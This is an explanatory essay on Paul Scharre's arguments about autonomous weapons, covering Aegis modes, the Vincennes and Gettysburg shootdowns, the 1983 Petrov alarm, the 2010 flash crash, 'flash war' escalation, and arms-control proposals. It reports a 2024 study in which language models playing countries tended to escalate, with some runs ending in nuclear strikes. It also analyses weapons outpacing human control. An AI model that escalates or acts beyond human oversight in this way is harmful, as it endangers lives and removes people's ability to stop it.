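Only Auto-Special makes Aegis a supervised autonomous weapon. A ship can use different settings for different threats at the same time, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The crew writes these rules, known as doctrine, months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew turns the doctrine on with the weapons disabled to see whether anything in the area would make Aegis fire. This test is safe because no voltage can reach the missiles unless an officer has turned a hardware key, the Fire Inhibit Switch.

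Scharre watched a crew demonstrate Aegis in a simulator under Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. In manual mode, the crew identified a threat and launched a missile in under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Even then, nothing could fire until an officer turned the key, and the officer turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. Galluch then had the crew destroy another of their own simulated missiles in mid-flight to show that they could still abort an attack after launch.

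A manual shot is fast enough that a ship can usually keep a human in the loop. Galluch would switch to Auto-Special only when many threats arrived together and the ten or twelve people on watch might miss one.

Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, chose from a few modes whose rules engineers had written years earlier. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire at the Tornado, while Galluch had 18 years' experience when he took command of his ship. Some of this contrast comes from the setting rather than the design. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews use their system every day at sea and so learn how good they themselves are. The Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages them from making the training hard.

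### The Vincennes and the two vetoes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. According to *Army of None*, an airliner and an Iranian F-14 fighter took off close together from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and the cruiser's crew confused their radar tracks. The airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, was on its normal route with its transponder on, but it did not answer the ship's warnings. The captain believed that a fighter was attacking and shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

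Scharre thinks that more automation might have helped. An automated system with well-written doctrine should not have fired at an aircraft that was on a commercial route and identifying itself, and the gun battle would not have distracted a computer.

The accident is a problem for the idea of the human as a fail-safe, because the human decision failed. The computer could be given a veto as well, as C-RAM does with its sectors around friendly aircraft. Suppose that the crew and the computer, each deciding alone, would wrongly fire at 1 friendly aircraft in 100 and wrongly ignore 1 real missile in 100, and that their errors are independent. If both must agree before the ship fires, it will shoot at only 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000, but it will ignore about 1 missile in 50. Against a salvo of 20 missiles, the chance of ignoring at least one is 33% with two vetoes and 18% with the computer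 alone. The double veto is clearly better for a single unidentified aircraft near a civilian airport. Under a heavy attack, it could lead to the loss of the ship, which is why Auto-Special exists.

### Can a military be that careful?

Scharre describes the Aegis and submarine communities as high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems with very few accidents through training, vigilance and learning from near misses. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme to control the design, materials, construction and testing of its submarines. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it had lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

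At the old rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about 13 submarines in those 40 years. The chance of losing no more than one would have been around 1 in 40,000, so luck doesn't explain the improvement. SUBSAFE may not explain all of it either, since the submarines of 1990 differed from those of 1920 in many other ways. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of normal accident theory.

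The safety record of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. The political scientist Scott Sagan began studying nuclear weapons safety in the United States expecting high-reliability theory to explain the lack of accidental detonations. He found a "long series of close calls" and reluctantly sided with Perrow. In 2007 a B-52 bomber flew between Air Force bases carrying six nuclear weapons without its crew knowing. Close calls are ambiguous evidence, though, because they show both that something went wrong and that something else prevented a disaster.

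Scharre gives three reasons to doubt that fully autonomous weapons could match the submariners' record. High-reliability organisations learn from daily operations, but militaries are at peace most of the time, and no exercise fully reproduces combat. An enemy will also look for weaknesses and exploit them until somebody notices, whereas people who cut corners in a power plant don't want it to fail. Finally, these organisations are reliable because their people can adapt, and a fully autonomous weapon operates without those people.

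The lack of wartime experience and the presence of an enemy are problems for every new weapon, including those that people control. Only the absence of people is specific to full autonomy, and how much it matters depends on the length of the mission. The owners of a drone that returns every evening can study what it did and correct the software overnight, but they can't do this while a drone patrols for weeks out of contact.

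### The Gettysburg

When *Army of None* came out in 2018, the Aegis community had gone nearly thirty years without another accident like that of the Vincennes. Then, early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). One crew ejected just before the missile reached their jet. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

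The Truman's group was under attack from Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many faults. The cruiser's friend-or-foe system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

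The investigators still blamed the captain, calling his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy removed him from command. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, roughly meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group.

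This incident weakens Scharre's assumption that a human who approves each target will prevent a second mistake, because that person can do so only if they learn of the first mistake before making the next decision. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report that something was wrong.

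The case supports Scharre's doubts about learning from experience. Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023, so the fleet had plenty of recent combat to learn from, but the Gettysburg had been in the area for only a few days.

The case also provides a real example of a flaw shared across a fleet. TWZ reports that a Navy officer told reporters the software problem with friend-or-foe identification was "across the board", and that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. More than 30 warships took part in the fighting, yet the shared flaw did not lead to mass fratricide. Other crews may have caught its errors, as Scharre would expect, or they may never have encountered the same combination of faults.

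### Friendly fire in 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack on the night of 1 March 2026, US time, and all six airmen survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. But The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot launched three missiles at them. If that is right, one human pilot made more mistaken attacks in a single encounter than the Gettysburg did.

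On 4 December another American aircraft brought down a US F-16. Phillips (2026) reports in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* that the military confirmed "incorrect targeting", so air defences were not to blame. Abraham writes in *Iran war* that the Pentagon is adopting that phrase in place of "friendly fire". The article's timeline of cases in the Middle East lists none for 2025.

None of these accidents involved a fully autonomous weapon. They show how often human-controlled weapons still hit friendly forces, which matters when comparing error rates. They are also consistent with Scharre's view that human control limits the size of an accident, since the worst of them destroyed three aircraft, but there is no comparable record for fully autonomous weapons.

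### American policy

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, and that version was in force when the Trump administration ordered a rewrite in June 2026. It allows autonomous weapons and does not require a human in the loop, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A captain who writes and tests Aegis doctrine in advance could meet that standard even in Auto-Special. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks like those Aegis faces.

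The 90 days allowed for the rewrite ran out in September. In July, Tan had argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of overhauling them. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, a year after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. Galluch told Scharre that understanding Aegis had been "a thirty-year process", and that if the military deployed a fully autonomous weapon, he would expect something like the Vincennes incident early on.

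## From weapon accidents to "flash war"

None of the accidents described so far started a war, but Scharre thinks that an accident could. In his scenario, two countries are close to fighting, and one of them sends an armed, fully autonomous drone to patrol the area between them. The drone finds an enemy radar, identifies it correctly and destroys it, although the government that sent the drone had not decided to open fire.

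Launching a Harpy is a decision to use lethal force, even if nobody knows which radar it will hit. A reusable drone may be sent only for reconnaissance, in which case the machine in effect decides whether hostilities begin. A commander might still prefer the drone to a crewed aircraft because it puts no pilot at risk, reacts faster and can defend itself if the enemy jams its radio.

Better target recognition would not prevent this accident, because the drone identified the radar correctly but misjudged the political situation. Soldiers often get vague orders for such moments. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre gives the example of telling troops that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. People can work with an order like that. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he adds, "Maybe they will." The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez,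 objects that language models already seem able to reason about context and stakes. That is a fair point against the 2016 report, which is mostly about software that follows fixed rules. But a government would have to trust the model's judgement in a kind of crisis that the model had encountered only in simulation.

The scenario also requires a commander to send the drone out with permission to choose its own targets. Scharre grants that countries may decide against this in peacetime, and a drone limited to targets that a human has already approved could not start a war in this way. Even if a drone destroyed a radar, war would follow only if the other side responded. An essay in the Australian defence publication The Forge warns that the other side may mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack. It may also welcome an excuse to fight, but a government that wants to avoid fighting can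 choose to believe that the drone malfunctioned.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors, but he told them that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that an American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, he also called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing, and later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

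Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do." But its programmers could have required radar confirmation of any satellite warning, and a system with that rule would have reached Petrov's conclusion. It would not have flagged an attack of only five missiles as odd unless somebody had anticipated that case. A more obedient officer might have passed the alarm on, and Scharre acknowledges that nobody knows how the Soviet leadership would have responded.

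Scharre cites other false alarms from a Chatham House study of 13 nuclear near misses. In 1979 a training tape left in an American computer looked like a Soviet attack until early-warning radars showed otherwise. The next year a faulty chip led commanders to tell the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and he was about to inform the president when the commanders discovered the mistake. In 1995 Russian officers brought Boris Yeltsin the nuclear briefcase because of a Norwegian research rocket.

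In all these cases people had time to check. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, put the flight time of ballistic missiles at 10 to 30 minutes and that of bombers and cruise missiles at up to several hours. Even someone with Petrov's judgment could do little if the whole exchange took ten seconds. The Petrov case also involved only one side's machine, which could raise an alarm but not fire. Scharre turns to the stock market for an example of rival machines reacting to each other faster than people can follow.

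### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes, though stocks recovered quickly. The official investigation traced the crash to a program selling a large number of futures contracts tied to a stock index. The program could have taken price and time into account, but nobody had set it up to do so. It finished the sale in 20 minutes, when a sale of that size would normally take about five hours. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in milliseconds, bought the contracts and resold them almost at once. This pushed the price down further and frightened other buyers away, as Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) explains.

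Other researchers dispute this account. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior official at the futures regulator called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the order imbalance that helped cause the crash. Scharre makes the weaker claim that automated trading at least made the crash worse. If the trader did manipulate other people's algorithms, the crash was partly an attack rather than an accident. The military equivalent would be a third country triggering a fight between two rivals' weapons. Neither rival could prevent that just by fixing bugs in its own software.

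Regulators responded with new "circuit breakers", rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too quickly. On one day in August 2015, they halted trading more than 1,000 times. Scharre takes this as a sign that the problem persists, though the safeguard also worked as intended each time.

An automatic safeguard had already helped on the day of the 2010 crash. It stopped the fall by pausing trading in the contract on the Chicago futures exchange for five seconds, and the price began to recover. No person could have called a pause that quickly. *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) proposed to diplomats that states consider "human circuit breakers" for autonomous weapons. The crash complicates that proposal, because a human circuit breaker works only if the weapons leave a person enough time to use it.

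### The argument in steps

The 2016 report uses the phrase "flash war" once, in its conclusion, for conflicts that "quickly spiral out of human control". The reasoning behind it is spread over several chapters. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Rivals keep their algorithms secret, so neither can test its weapons against the other's.
2. Speed is an advantage in combat, so if one side automates, the other is under pressure to follow.
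3. When the two sides' weapons meet, they will sometimes interact in ways that nobody predicted.
4. War has no referee who can halt play, as a regulator can halt trading.
5. So fighting may spread faster than people on either side can decide to stop it.

American officials were worried about the second step at the time. According to Altmann and Sauer, Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only when events moved too fast for humans to react, but that it might face a competitor with fewer scruples. *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (Scharre, 2018) quotes him asking two months later how the country would respond if rivals' "Terminators" made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

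The third step requires more than surprise, because two weapons could unexpectedly ignore each other. For a flash war, each side's reaction has to provoke a larger one. Amazon prices for a biology textbook escalated in this way in 2011. One bookseller's program always charged 1.27059 times a second seller's price, and the second seller's program always charged 0.9983 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by 1.27059 × 0.9983, or about 1.27. From a starting price of $50 (an invented figure), 55 rounds would take it to about $24 million. The real price peaked at $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed.

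The same arithmetic applies to two automated forces. Suppose that side A answers every attack with *a* times the force it has just suffered, and side B with *b* times. An exchange that begins with force *F* will have grown after *n* rounds to

*F* × (*ab*)^*n*.

If both multipliers are 1.2, ten rounds make the exchange about 38 times as violent. If both are 0.9, it shrinks to 12% of its original size. The formula leaves out speed, which determines whether the ten rounds last, say, ten hours or ten seconds, and so whether anyone can interrupt them. Secrecy matters because each government knows only its own multiplier, while whether the exchange grows depends on the product of the two. In a real battle, the growth would also stop once one side ran out of weapons within reach.

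As for the fourth step, a country could build circuit breakers into its own weapons without waiting for a referee, but the Defense One essay explains why it might not use them. In the essay's example, two countries have computer networks that automatically hack back at any attacker. If one side's operators notice what is happening and switch their system off, the other side can keep attacking unopposed. Neither side wants to stop first, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

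### Where the idea came from

The phrase "flash war" appeared in the Defense One essay in April 2015, ten months before Scharre's report. Its author, Velez-Green (2015), was then a research intern in the CNAS programme that Scharre directed. A second Defense One article, *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, used the phrase a day later. CNAS listed both on its website, so people there may have been using the phrase before anyone published it. The primer that Scharre and two colleagues wrote for UN delegates that month also made the comparison with the flash crash. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made the same comparison in undated remarks that Stanford CIS's *How Real-Life AI Rivals 'Terminator'* reproduces.

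The worry about speed predates the crash. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, credits it to the physicist Jürgen Altmann, who wrote in 2004 that autonomous weapons "would create strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". Altmann's frequent co-author Mark Gubrud recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that he began thinking about a ban after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. He feared that once fighting had started, its speed and complexity would put the machines beyond human control. Scharre's contribution was to connect this fear with accident theory and bring it to a much larger audience.

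Scharre's speech to the UN's group of experts in November 2017, *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, was about which decisions in war need human judgement, and he mentioned neither the crash nor escalation. The following year he made "Flash War" the title of one part of *Army of None*, with chapters on an arms race in speed, autonomy in cyberspace and the rise of intelligent machines. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), an extract from his article in *Foreign Policy*, adds the idea of a "battlefield singularity", Chinese military writers' term for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. In the later 80,000 Hours interview he said reaching it might take several decades.

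### Studies and wargames

Altmann and Sauer developed the argument furthest. They imagine two swarms of drones close together during a crisis, each programmed to react within a split second because the side that waits may lose its swarm. Sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, or a sudden movement by the other side, could then start the fighting. They also warn that a government may be tempted to strike first deliberately, because swarms are cheap and hard to defend against, and using them puts no soldiers at risk. They concede that none of this escalation would occur against an opponent without such weapons.

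Altmann and Sauer write that their claim is not merely theoretical, because runaway interactions between algorithms already happen in commerce. The textbook and the flash crash show that such interactions can happen between competing programs, but not how often they would happen between competing weapons or how far they would go. Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) is also an argument, based on military history and deterrence research, about how faster weapons and weaker human control would affect stability.

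Yuna Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which human players handled a crisis in Asia where autonomous weapons were common. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve. This makes the problem worse than a race for speed alone, since a government might take people out of the loop precisely because doing so looks dangerous. Scharre had noted in 2016 that states sometimes take risks deliberately to frighten an opponent. Still, the machines in such a game behave as its designers expect them to, and one game can't show how likely the result is.

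In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight imaginary countries, choosing actions from a list that ran from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tried tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The models reacted to one another, so the experiment could have revealed a spiral. But each turn stood for a day, which would have given a human government time to overrule them. The results are evidence about the choices of those five models, which much newer ones have since replaced. Of these studies, only the RAND game dealt with machine speed, and neither side in it used real weapons software.

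### Trades are faster than tanks

A trading program can sell a billion dollars' worth of shares without moving anything physical, but an army has to get its weapons to the target, which can take minutes for a missile and weeks for a division. This delay rules out a flash war between forces that are far apart, but not between swarms or warships already within range of each other, or between computer networks. Velez-Green's example of networks that hack back is the fastest case, though he noted that hacking back was not American policy and would be extremely hard to do.

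Another objection is that political leaders decide whether to go to war. A clash between two swarms might be over before a president heard about it, and the president would then have hours or days to decide how to respond. On this view, machines could cause a flash battle, but it would become a war only if people escalated it. That seems right for the near future. Scharre can reply that leaders who have just lost several ships will be under great pressure to retaliate, and may not believe that the attack was an accident. He also describes a broader scenario in which machines do the fighting along an entire front and people can only adjust the machines' instructions, but he places it decades away.

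There is also no flash war on record. This is weaker evidence against the risk than it might seem, because militaries have seldom used air defences in their automatic modes in war, though Scharre told 80,000 Hours that they have had such systems since at least the 1980s. The closest of his own cases is the 2003 clash between an F-16 and a Patriot battery, in which the automated battery provoked an attack by the aircraft. But both were American, a human pilot fired the missile, and the clash ended after that one shot.

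Scharre and colleagues say in their 2015 primer that automated missile defences could strengthen stability, since an attack that will probably fail is less tempting. The flash-war argument applies best to weapons that can strike the other side's forces, because a system that only shoots down incoming missiles gives the enemy nothing to retaliate for.

### Rules of the road

Scharre ended his report by asking governments to be more open about their policies and to agree on "rules of the road" for autonomy in weapons. He did not say what the rules should be. One possible rule, based on the arithmetic above, is that automated weapons should answer an attack with less force than they received. But a military that expects a massed attack will not want to promise a weak response.

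Gubrud rejected the idea within months. He argued that people would struggle to stay calm while their machines reported an attack, and that the weapons might already be fighting by the time anyone had identified a false alarm. He wanted a ban, and thought that countries unable to agree on something so simple were unlikely to agree on a complicated system of rules. The Cold War gives some reason to doubt this. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea, while both went on building warships. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre used it as a model for a proposed agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

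Altmann and Sauer also prefer a ban. They consider an agreement to keep swarms apart, or to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets, but expect no country with autonomous weapons to accept the loss of military power. A ban would be hard to verify, though, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and the only difference may be a box that an operator ticks on a screen.

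Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a partial solution in which each weapon would record the data leading up to every attack, including the human command. The country would keep the record, while a sealed device stored a "hash", a short code calculated from the record that would no longer match if anyone altered it. If another country later alleged a violation, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the code. This might deter cheating in peacetime, but it would do little in the first minute of a crisis, when each side may fear that the other has just set its weapons to attack without a human command.

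Any ban would probably come out of the UN talks in Geneva. These began almost two years before Scharre's report, so their existence doesn't show that his argument persuaded anyone. By April 2017, according to Altmann and Sauer, 19 governments had called for a ban. A ban could become a sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already prohibits blinding laser weapons without outlawing lasers. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.
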